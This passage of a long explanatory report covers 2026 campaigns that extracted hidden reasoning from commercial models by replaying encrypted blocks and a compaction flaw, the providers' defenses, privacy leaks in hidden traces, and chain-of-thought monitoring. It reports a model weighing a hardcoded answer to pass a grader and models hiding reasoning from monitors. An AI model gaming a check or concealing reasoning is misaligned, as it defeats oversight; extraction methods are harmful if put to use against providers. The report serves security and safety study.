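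Anthropic gave some grounds for naming the three companies. It used metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign fit that company's published product plans. Outsiders can't check the metadata, but the claims are specific enough for the companies to dispute. None of the three had publicly disputed them when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

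The US government soon sided with the companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an April memo in which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Chinese campaigns were using jailbreaks "to expose proprietary information". On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

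An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objected that American companies were presenting distillation, a widely accepted industry technique, as theft and a security threat. This is a fair reply to complaints about distillation in general, and the American agencies acknowledged that distillation is legitimate. It is a weaker defense of using fraudulent accounts or recovering text that a company has encrypted.

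### Replayed blocks at Anthropic

Anthropic's accusations grew over the summer. In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, it said that Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Asia Times. By September the company had a much higher count for Alibaba and had added several other developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of them:

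| Company | What it did, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Had Claude write its reasoning into its answers | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Replayed encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Replayed encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Captured Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
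| Xiaomi | Sent its own customers' sessions to Claude and saved the replies | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It accused MiniMax of reselling access to American models through a shell company to collect the customers' conversations.

The entries for Moonshot and DeepSeek are the clearest evidence that someone outside research used the flaw Green had found. Anthropic's API gave the two companies a summary and an encrypted block, as it would any customer. They saved the blocks and later, in a different session, got Claude to turn them back into readable reasoning. Anthropic doesn't specify which Claude model did this, so it's unclear whether the companies used cheap models, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

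Green had reported this kind of replay to Anthropic in May, and the company had told him it saw no security implications. Anthropic later said that two competitors were exploiting it by July. They may not have learned of it from Green's May 29 post, since Anthropic doesn't date the first replay and its count for Moonshot begins in May.

It is much harder to tell how many traces they obtained, because the exchange counts cover all the exchanges Anthropic attributes to each campaign. In one ten-day period, for example, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted the reasoning behind them, but Anthropic does not say how many.

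Anthropic is more specific about Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and operates abroad as Z.ai. It reports that over ten days in June, 770,609 exchanges went through the system Zhipu used to clean up Claude's captured reasoning. If each exchange dealt with one trace, that would be almost three times the roughly 280,000 traces that Griot and colleagues collected from each of their open teachers. Some exchanges may have been repeats or dealt with only part of a trace, so the number of traces could be much lower.

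Alibaba's campaign, by far the largest, did not use the encrypted blocks. Anthropic calls what Alibaba collected reasoning transcripts, but a model asked to reason in its answer may write something different from its hidden trace. This difference may not matter much for training. Anthropic believes the text helped train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen models. If so, that complicates some of the comparisons described earlier, because Griot and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model as one of their freely available teachers, and part of what that model could teach may have come from Claude.

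A company that Anthropic doesn't name sent over 12,000 requests in a single experiment, each trying a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the company used them in a larger campaign. A defense that stops 99.9% of techniques would still let through about 12 of 12,000, and whoever was extracting the reasoning could keep using those until the model's developer noticed.

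Anthropic has reasons to stress the threat, since it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for them. It calls its attributions high-confidence but has published little of the evidence connecting the accounts in the September accusations to particular companies. The claim that someone replayed the blocks is easier to accept than the attribution, because Anthropic could see the requests on its own servers and Panfilov and colleagues had independently shown that such replays worked.

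### The campaign against OpenAI

OpenAI made its own accusation on September 30. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the earliest observed activity was in the first week of July. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model write it out in another. Green had reported this weakness, and OpenAI had called it unreproducible. The operators did not crack the encryption or get into OpenAI's databases, and they could not read users' saved conversations directly.

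*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1 and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests from some 4,000 users that fit the pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. If every request on July 24 and 25 had produced a complete trace, the operators would have gained 16,000 traces in two days, more than the 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment. The yield was probably much lower, since Panfilov and colleagues had to make repeated attempts to recover traces from OpenAI's models. But the figure also leaves out the rest of July. The average of about four requests per user suggests that the operators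 were spreading requests across many accounts, which makes each account look less unusual.

Some of the earliest activity might have come from researchers. Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests in early July, and five weeks earlier Green had publicly invited others to continue his work. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Research is a much less likely explanation for the thousands of users in late July.

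OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. It gave no technical evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using the same technique in the same months, which makes the attribution more plausible. But the two accusations may not be independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and one company's suspicions could have influenced the other's. Even if OpenAI is right about who sent the requests, that doesn't prove Moonshot trained a model on the results.

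### The resemblance between Kimi K3 and Claude

Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying in the models themselves by comparing reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 with the reasoning of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, the results suggest that Moonshot might have found a way to take reasoning from American models.

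In one example, Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with the opening words of Opus's reasoning on a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, then let Kimi continue. Both models' traces treat the photons as particles that cannot share a cavity, then convert the problem into an easier one about another kind of particle. Both also mention that the ring shape requires care.

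The visible answers were even more alike. Each began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", followed by nearly identical sentences, including the statement that "double occupancy is forbidden".

This resemblance is suggestive, but it has innocent or less serious explanations. The researchers had given Kimi the first words of Opus's reasoning, and language models tend to continue in the style they are given. The conversion that both models used is standard in physics, so two competent models could easily choose it independently. In the passages that the paper prints, Kimi also considers whether the problem's formula counts each link between cavities twice, which Opus does not mention.

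Training on Claude's visible answers could explain why the visible answers match so closely. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting those answers on a large scale, and Moonshot could also have obtained Claude's text from people who resell transcripts. Neither source would require a leak of hidden reasoning. The match would be stronger evidence of a leak if it were closest in the reasoning and much weaker in models from companies with no access to Claude's traces.

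Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any lab could obtain the raw reasoning of the most capable models and train on it.

The comparison also does not help settle OpenAI's accusation. It concerns Claude's reasoning, not that of OpenAI's models, and the activity at OpenAI peaked only weeks before the paper came out, so traces collected then would probably have come too late to shape Kimi K3.

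### The second leak at OpenAI

In response to the July campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up and expanded its network monitoring. Johnson reports that it also fixed the bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. But when OpenAI announced these changes on September 30, customers could still recover hidden reasoning another way.

Researchers at the security company Xint had discovered the second flaw in August. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes how Xint first confirmed that Panfilov and colleagues' method no longer worked. OpenAI had stopped customers from passing one model's reasoning block to a different model, but it had not placed the same restriction on compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it.

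Compaction condenses the whole conversation, including the hidden reasoning, and returns the result to the customer in a new encrypted package. This did not trigger the check OpenAI had added, because the model that condensed the reasoning was the same one that had produced it. Other models would still accept the new package, so an outsider could use it to pass the reasoning to another model and recover it there, even though the original encrypted block could no longer be passed between models.

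In the clinic described earlier, this is as if the receptionist had started turning away any box of notes meant for a different doctor. The doctor who wrote the notes could still open the box, copy them into a shorter file and lock that file in a new box, which every other doctor would accept. The rule worked as intended, but it restricted only the original box, so the content of the notes could still reach other doctors.

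In Xint's short published example, the API counted 405 tokens of hidden reasoning for a small programming problem, and the recovered text reads like hurried notes with words missing. Becker reports that the method also worked at every level of reasoning effort Xint tried, up to the maximum. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to collect traces in bulk. But the vulnerability existed in the months after OpenAI shut down the July campaign, when the campaign's operators had good reason to look for another way to get traces.

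OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on October 23 and paid Xint a $6,000 bounty. Xint published its account three days later. The bounty was about a fifth of what Panfilov and colleagues spent on API use for their study, and surely far less than a supply of traces would be worth to a rival. Still, the payment shows that OpenAI had come to treat recovery of its models' reasoning as a security problem.

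Johnson says OpenAI's first fix stopped users from moving encrypted reasoning between conversations, but Becker says the August measures only stopped them from moving it between models. OpenAI may have made several changes at different times, or a check on conversations may not have applied to compaction. Becker tested the system from outside, so his account is better evidence than Johnson's of what customers could still do, though not of what OpenAI had changed internally.

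The first fix targeted the route that attackers had used. Closing it quickly was sensible, since a campaign was under way and a block that no other model will read is harder to exploit. But OpenAI needed to prevent customers from getting hidden reasoning into any setting where a model would repeat it. Protecting the original block achieves this only if nothing else carries the same information. If a feature decrypts the reasoning and writes new text from it, that text needs restrictions at least as strict as those on the original block.

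That takes much more work than adding a check to one kind of block. The company has to find every feature that reads hidden reasoning, work out where its output can go, and repeat this whenever it adds a feature or a model. An attacker needs only one feature that the company has missed. OpenAI did not disclose what it changed on October 23, so outsiders could not tell whether it had blocked every route or just one more. It announced a broader set of defenses only in November.

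## What the fixes changed, how well they work and what they cost

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited where a reasoning block can be used, made their models less likely to repeat hidden reasoning, and banned large groups of copiers' accounts. By the companies' own measurements, these steps cut the extraction of reasoning by at least 90%. Much about how well they work is still uncertain, however, and they also cause problems for honest developers.

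### Limiting where a model can read a trace

The most thorough fix is to keep traces on the company's own servers, as OpenAI does by default. The customer then has no encrypted block to replay, publish by accident or save until someone finds a new flaw, and the company can delete a trace whenever it likes. But the customer's software still has to tell the server which stored trace to use, so the server has to check that the customer is allowed to use it. Storing traces also conflicts with the promise of zero data retention, so a company that wants customers who require it needs encrypted blocks as well.

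Binding a block to its conversation prevents a customer from opening it anywhere else. OpenAI's API does this for GPT-6.2, and Anthropic's does it for several recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, when a block comes back, the API checks that the earlier messages, the available tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. If a customer rewrites the user's message in the fourth turn of a ten-turn conversation, the reasoning from the first three turns is still valid, but the reasoning from the fourth turn onward is not, because the text before it has changed.

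This check stops a copier from moving reasoning into a new conversation or changing the messages before it. It doesn't stop a copier who keeps the history unchanged and asks for the reasoning in the next message, because an honest customer's history would look the same.

Anthropic introduced the check gradually. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because the company saw the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, it applies to every account. This gave established businesses time to adapt their software but left older accounts exempt from it on the first four models.

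On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also ties each block to the account that created it or to linked accounts, such as others in the same organization. This protects people who publish session logs but doesn't stop a copier who works from a single account.

The account check also gives Anthropic a limited way to revoke blocks, which means making valid ones unusable. If Anthropic bans an account, nobody can use the blocks that account collected with these models from a new, unlinked account. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the check. A company could revoke blocks more broadly by retiring the key that opens them. Old stockpiles would then be useless to anyone who later found a new flaw, but customers would also lose the reasoning in every conversation saved under that key. Google has chosen the opposite approach, and according to its documentation, its thought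 signatures never expire. Revoking blocks doesn't affect text that a copier has already recovered.

The restriction that most directly addressed the July attacks stopped weakly guarded models from reading the reasoning of better guarded ones. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI prevents older model series with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic has a similar rule for some of its models. Anyone trying to copy a model's capabilities must then extract the reasoning from a model with stronger defenses, which should take more attempts and cost more per attempt. Honest customers can no longer start a task on an expensive model and hand it, with its reasoning, to a cheap one.

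### Keeping the model from repeating what it reads

A model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so its answer can reveal the contents of even a perfectly bound block. OpenAI therefore trains its models on attacks that worked in the past, so that they recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning.

Many honest requests resemble these attacks. Someone who gets the answer "17" to the pencil problem may well ask how the model found it. A good reply would explain why 17 is impossible and why every higher number works, and that explanation would overlap with the hidden trace. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. The model has to distinguish honest requests from attacks, and it will sometimes mistake each for the other.

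OpenAI adds classifiers, separate AI models that sort text into categories, as a second check on that judgment. One checks the customer's request for signs of attempted extraction, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning. When a model uses a tool, the customer's software also receives the text that the model sends to the tool, such as a search query. O'Shei explains that OpenAI scans this text too before it reaches the customer, so that the model cannot put its reasoning there instead of in the answer.

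Catching a leaked trace with an output classifier is easier than training a model to refuse the right requests, because the company can check the output for passages from the hidden trace. But paraphrases are harder to catch than copies, and a strict filter would start to block good explanations. Screening also adds computation to every request, including the great majority from people who aren't trying to copy anything.

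### Banning groups of accounts

The pattern of a copier's requests is often more revealing than any single request. In its February report on distillation, Anthropic gave the example of a request for careful, fully explained data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company noticed DeepSeek's alleged campaign partly because many accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

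OpenAI looks for similar connections and closes whole groups of accounts together. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer. The rise could mean that OpenAI had become better at finding copiers or that there were more of them.

Bans work against methods that checking reasoning blocks can't stop, including collecting ordinary answers. They make a campaign slower and more expensive but rarely end it. Anthropic found that resellers replaced each banned account and spread their traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms so that no single ban would cut them off. The companies now exchange technical clues about these networks, which makes it harder for a banned operator to start again with a competitor.

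The fixes burden people who resemble copiers or share a service with them. One reseller mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so closing its accounts would have cut off both groups. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people running fraudulent accounts often posed as these.

OpenAI also revised its usage policies, with the changes in force since November 20. The policies forbid customers to use its models to write training data, invent training tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. They also explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by someone who does so for another party and trains no model. Businesses that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now need prior approval, but those that only build the models into their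 own apps do not. The rules won't deter an operator who already uses false identities, but they give OpenAI clear grounds for closing middlemen's accounts.

### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested its defenses by having six AI models try to extract reasoning from its own models. The attackers had only the information that an outside customer would have, and they could change their approach in response to the replies. The average success rates, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, were:

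| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The first figure suggests that the earlier fixes were not enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after it had shut down the July campaign and after Panfilov and colleagues' original method had stopped working. Attackers with no inside knowledge could still recover the model's earlier reasoning more than half the time.

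The improvement since then is very large, but the test does not show what caused it. The two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so GPT-6.2 Astra might have resisted better even with the old safeguards. OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards, some of which it has begun to add to that model. The cause matters less to OpenAI's customers than to other developers, who need to know which measures are worth copying.

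Comparing the rows hints at which fixes helped. To recover reasoning from an earlier request, an attacker needs the model to read that reasoning again, so a check on the conversation's history can help. The check cannot help when the attacker asks for the reasoning behind the answer the model is currently writing, because the model doesn't need to reread any old reasoning. The drop from 22.9% to 0.9% must therefore be due to training, screening or differences between the models. Earlier reasoning went from the easier target to the harder one, as one would expect if binding accounted for much of the improvement there.

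An average of 0.2% can also describe very different situations. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, a copier needs on average

attempts per trace = 1 ÷ p

If every attempt had the same chance of success, a copier would need an average of about 2 attempts per trace at a 54.0% success rate and 500 at 0.2%. Collecting 10,000 traces would then take about 5 million attempts instead of about 18,500, which would be expensive and hard to hide. But a 0.2% average could also mean that one technique in 500 works every time and the rest fail, in which case a copier would need only that one. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry it after each update, which guards against known techniques but not new ones.

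The test can only measure the kinds of attack that the six models tried. Xint found its flaw by examining how one feature of the API handled hidden reasoning, and an attacker that focuses on persuading a model might never look there. The test also wouldn't count copying a model through trace inversion or by training on an agent's visible actions, because neither method extracts the real trace.

A low success rate is also easy to achieve by refusing too much, since a model that refused every request would score 0% in both rows. Judging the defenses properly requires knowing how often they stop legitimate requests, and 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's document doesn't give this figure.

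### Anthropic's results

On October 12, Anthropic reported "early evidence" in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company on a narrower measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which it said was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

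In a short description on its page, Anthropic also says it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. A fall in extracted reasoning does not establish that reduction, because a copier who can no longer get the reasoning may keep collecting answers and summaries.

Anthropic's figure has one advantage over OpenAI's in that it reflects the efforts of real copiers with money at stake. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would fall if copiers switched to a method it misses, just as it would if they gave up. 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, so it may leave out traffic through the other cloud services that sell access to Claude, some of which copiers had used before.

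The range from 90% to 99% is also wide, since a 90% cut leaves ten times as many traces as a 99% cut. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in Zhipu's system over ten days in June. If each one had yielded a trace, the same effort would yield about 77,000 traces after a 90% cut and about 7,700 after a 99% cut. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 examples to train a small student. Collecting that many would take a copier between one and two days in the first case and about two weeks in the second. Neither cut would stop someone who wants to train a small model on mathematics, but the difference would matter to a rival that needs millions of long traces for a large model.

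Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave an error rate. Its measures included a two-stage classifier to recognize attempts at extraction, and 日本時事新聞 reports that they wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is a small share, but agents send many requests. For an agent that sends 200 in the course of a task, an error rate of exactly 0.1% would give a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

that the classifier wrongly stops at least one. This is an upper estimate for a typical agent, and it assumes that errors strike at random. In practice they probably cluster, so that most developers never see one while a few, perhaps those whose work involves discussing a model's reasoning, see them often. Anthropic charges for the requests it stops and listed this among the drawbacks of its measures.

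Google's API needed the most repair after July, but the company seems to have published no comparable account of what it changed or how well the changes work.

### What honest developers pay

Binding reasoning to a conversation's history inconveniences developers, many of whom have good reasons to edit that history. A long conversation costs more to process with every turn, so their software may replace old messages with a summary or cut a tool's output down to the useful part. It may also insert reminders for the model, or add and remove tools as the work changes. The API can't distinguish these edits from the changes a copier might make.

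The coding agent investigating why a website logs people out opens a long file early in the task. Twenty steps later, the developer's software shortens that file in the history to save money. This invalidates all the reasoning after the file, so the model may have to work through explanations it had already ruled out. Anthropic bills hidden reasoning as output, so the customer pays for that work twice. The reply also takes longer, and 日本時事新聞 notes that its quality may suffer.

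How much reasoning the model loses depends on where the edits fall and how often they happen. Changing the latest message discards little, while changing something near the beginning discards nearly everything. Software that trims old material at every step could therefore leave the model without its earlier reasoning for most of a task, and the extra output could easily cost more than the trimming saves.

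When a conversation's history has been changed, OpenAI's API automatically drops the affected reasoning and carries on, while Anthropic's returns an error by default. Developers using Anthropic's API can choose to have the reasoning dropped instead, and the reply then lists what the API removed. An error can suddenly break a product, but the developer can see what is wrong. If the reasoning is dropped automatically, the product keeps running, and the developer may notice only that it has become slower and more expensive. Anthropic recommends dropping reasoning only as a temporary measure, because doing so can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

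Both companies want developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and to use the companies' compaction features when a conversation gets too long. Anthropic's version condenses older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. Anthropic also has a feature for changing tools mid-conversation. Both Anthropic features are still in testing. Developers who adopt these methods keep the model's reasoning and may save money, since an unchanged history lets the API reuse processing it has already done.

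Developers also give up some control. One who wrote a summarizer for legal documents, for example, may have to replace it with the provider's general one or accept losing the reasoning. Compaction has to read the hidden reasoning, so the companies are directing more customers to the kind of feature that leaked at OpenAI until October 23.

### Showing altered traces instead

A company could avoid some of these drawbacks by showing users a trace altered so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes a test of the method of that name. The teacher still solved 80% of the problems, but students trained on its altered traces scored about 45% instead of 62%. Most of the text looked reasonable, with occasional oddities such as computer error codes in a school problem about money. The speaker expected that a copier could get around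 the method, and filtering out such oddities would be an obvious first step. The results from 2026 are discouraging. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can undo the damage in some students. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several ways of protecting a model's output and found that only one, removing the reasoning, greatly lowered a student's mathematics score, from 67.8% to 31.4%. Even that had no effect on the student's ability to write code. Altered traces may also be of little use to honest readers who want to check the reasoning, because they could not tell a planted oddity from a real mistake.

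## What concealment costs users and outside oversight

When a company hides a reasoning trace, it may also be hiding the user's own data. Panfilov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on booking a flight for an invented person and found the person's name, passport details, date of birth and payment card in the hidden reasoning. A real customer's software would have kept that text in an encrypted block that the customer could not read. The customer could delete the whole block but not redact individual details.

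### Private data in the hidden reasoning

Models are often less discreet in their reasoning than in their answers. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, found that letting models reason for longer made their answers more cautious but put more sensitive data into the reasoning. (This is Tommaso Green, not the cryptographer Matthew Green.)

Telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning does not seem to help. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave open models the records of three invented people and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. The user then tried to get someone else's data. Among the four model families that can reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. An instruction not to repeat personal data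 in the reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked data in the reasoning, the answer or both. These rates come from deliberate attempts to extract data, so everyday use should produce fewer leaks. However, another model copied protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

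Encrypted reasoning also accumulates in local logs, where few people think to look. In *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, the developer jqit_suwa counted 5,419 reasoning blocks, totaling 19.6 megabytes of unreadable text, in local logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some developers publish such logs so that others can repeat or continue their work.

In an August 2026 study, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 published sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks using weaker models that could still read them. One AI model flagged possible private data, and a second checked the flagged items. By this count, 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%) contained at least one sensitive item. Sessions averaged 47 blocks, so even a small risk per block becomes a larger risk per session.

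The 0.3% may well be too low. The first model flagged 27,165 blocks, but the second judged only 6,950 of them and confirmed about 15% of those. If the same share of the rest were genuine, the total would be about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%. This estimate is rough, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 6,950, and they told the second model to count doubtful items as genuine.

Some of the sessions were benchmark runs, in which much of the personal data was invented. Without those, the researchers had 704 different items from genuine user sessions:

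| Item | Found in the hidden reasoning | Of these, nowhere in the visible log |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens and private keys | 31 | 3 |
| Names | 130 | 4 |
| Postal addresses | 36 | 5 |
| Email addresses | 30 | 3 |
| File and repository paths | 279 | 24 |
| Other | 103 | 12 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

The total overstates the leak's severity because two-fifths of the items are file or repository paths, which are mostly harmless. The API keys are more serious because each is a secret code that lets software use a service on someone's account. But the researchers counted any well-formed key or password, and some owners may already have canceled theirs.

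For 640 of the items, the user had published the same thing in visible text, so the encrypted copy added little at first. It matters once the user notices the mistake and deletes the visible copy, because the encrypted copy remains. The other 64 are more troubling, since someone checking the log would have found nothing to delete. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some users had cleaned the visible text before publishing it, or that the model had brought in the item from its saved memory. A few may also be errors, because if the weaker model copied a key with one wrong character, the copy would not match the visible original.

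Asking a model to remove secrets from a log can create new hidden copies of them. The model has to find each secret and choose a replacement, and it may write the secret out in its reasoning while doing so. The newest encrypted block then contains the secret, even though the visible log is clean. Panfilov and colleagues found this repeatedly. In one session, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex recalled the API keys it had to remove before the user published a project on GitHub. In another, a user pasted an API key into the chat, and Claude Haiku 4.5 copied it into its reasoning with a reminder not to repeat it in the answer.

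### What the fixes mean for published logs

The fixes closed the known ways of reading these blocks, but the blocks remain in public logs and any downloaded copies. Binding new blocks does not protect the older ones, and as long as the old keys work, another flaw like OpenAI's compaction leak could expose them again. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retiring the old keys. To avoid disrupting customers with paused work, they suggest a transition period in which a company reissues old blocks to anyone who can prove that the session is theirs.

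In their blog post, Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise users to treat any sensitive information in a shared log's reasoning as breached, which for a password or API key means replacing it. Before sharing a new log, users should delete all the reasoning blocks, even if the visible text appears to contain nothing sensitive. The paper also warns against keeping raw logs in shared workspaces. However, once the blocks are deleted, anyone who resumes the session has to do so without the model's earlier reasoning.

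Companies could delete each trace once the model has answered, as some already offer to do, though the model would then lose its reasoning between turns. Panfilov and colleagues also want companies to tell users when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning. Hidden blocks could also carry harmful content or planted instructions that the user cannot notice.

### Summaries that misdescribe the reasoning

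Without the trace, a user depends on the summary to learn how the model reached its answer. Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with recovered traces on problems from the 2025 AIME. They kept only recovered traces whose length was within 5% of the original's, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They then inspected every pair of summary and trace.

In the clearest mismatch between summary and trace, Opus had to find the point with the smallest total distance to the corners of a pentagon. The summary begins with "working through this pentagon problem using the law of cosines" and continues with an orderly calculation. In the recovered trace, Opus first identifies the question as a known AIME problem and gives the correct answer, 60. It then mixes bits of geometry with attempts to recall more of the solution, before deciding to compute the answer properly. A reader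 of the summary would think Opus had worked out the answer, when it had apparently remembered it. This matters to anyone judging the model's ability, because a model that remembers one published solution may fail on a new problem of the same kind.

Opus gave the answer before deriving it in 9 of the 18 traces. The paper counts eight of the nine corresponding summaries as also giving the answer first. In the ninth, "Let me verify by computing" became "Let me set up coordinates", which makes a check look like a derivation. This count doesn't quite fit the printed examples, since the ninth summary also opens with the answer and the pentagon summary does not. Either way, most of the summaries correctly showed that the answer came first.

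Other summaries had different errors. On one geometry problem, Opus tentatively recalled an area, marked it with a question mark and then dropped it. The summary stated a version of that value as fact, then gave the correct, different area a little later. On a problem about pairing letters, GPT-5.6 Sol's trace counted 1,920 favorable pairings out of 10,395, but the summary contained no mathematics, only remarks about how to present the answer. The researchers think a less capable model writes the summaries, which would explain such errors.

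These examples prove that a summary can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens. There are only 33 pairs, all from one exam whose answers were already public, so remembered answers are probably much more common there than in ordinary work. The researchers were also looking for bad cases, and the recovered text may not be exact, which weakens any example that depends on one phrase. The paper's claim of a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries is too strong for this evidence. Now that the companies have closed the known leaks, outsiders can't easily run a larger comparison.

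Showing the full trace would remove the summarizer's errors but not those in the trace itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models internally settled on an answer with when their traces reached it. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. Even a full trace can therefore make an answer look like the result of steps the model wrote after settling on it.

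### The case for showing traces

The most direct argument for showing traces is that users could check the model's work. Developers wanted to do this when Google replaced its traces with summaries in 2025, but raw traces are hard to use. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in traces complained that they were too long and repetitive, and had trouble following them when the model corrected itself. Some turned to web searches or their own knowledge. One wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors. Such a tool would need the trace, so people's difficulty reading traces is not a good reason to withhold them from people's software.

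Even an expert would struggle to follow some traces. Panfilov and colleagues found that OpenAI's models often reason in clipped, repetitive fragments. Summarizing these in readable prose helps users follow the general idea but hides how obscure the original was.

Showing traces would also let more people watch for misbehavior. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that an automated monitor with access to an agent's reasoning was very successful at catching attempts to subvert programming tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Outsiders who see only answers, actions and summaries are mostly limited to the weaker method.

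*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a reasoning trace may contain things that training penalizes in answers, such as an intention to misbehave, because reinforcement learning rewards the final result and does not directly supervise the trace. Having the model reason in its visible answer is a poor replacement. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found that models aware of being monitored conceal more in the visible answer than in their separate reasoning.

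Panfilov and colleagues illustrated what outside readers might find by searching the recovered traces for the word "cheat", which turned up several apparent cases. In one, GPT-5.2 had to write a program that used a quantum circuit to find the factors of 15. It considered returning 3 and 5 whatever the circuit produced, then decided to attempt the real calculation and fall back on 3 and 5 if it failed. A reviewer might notice this fallback in the finished program, but the trace also shows that the model was thinking about what the grader would check. The researchers concede that many traces are too cryptic to search reliably this way.

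They favor letting a broad public read the reasoning, at least from a safety standpoint, and suggest that companies might stop encrypting the traces of older models. This would probably harm a company less than publishing traces from its newest models, since rivals can learn more from the best model. It would also do less for safety, because people understand the behavior of the newest models least.

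### The case for hiding them

One argument for hiding traces is that it lets a model consider dangerous material without showing it to the user. Opus's reasoning about stealing cars, described earlier, is a mild example. This is a good reason to withhold some passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not to hide everything.

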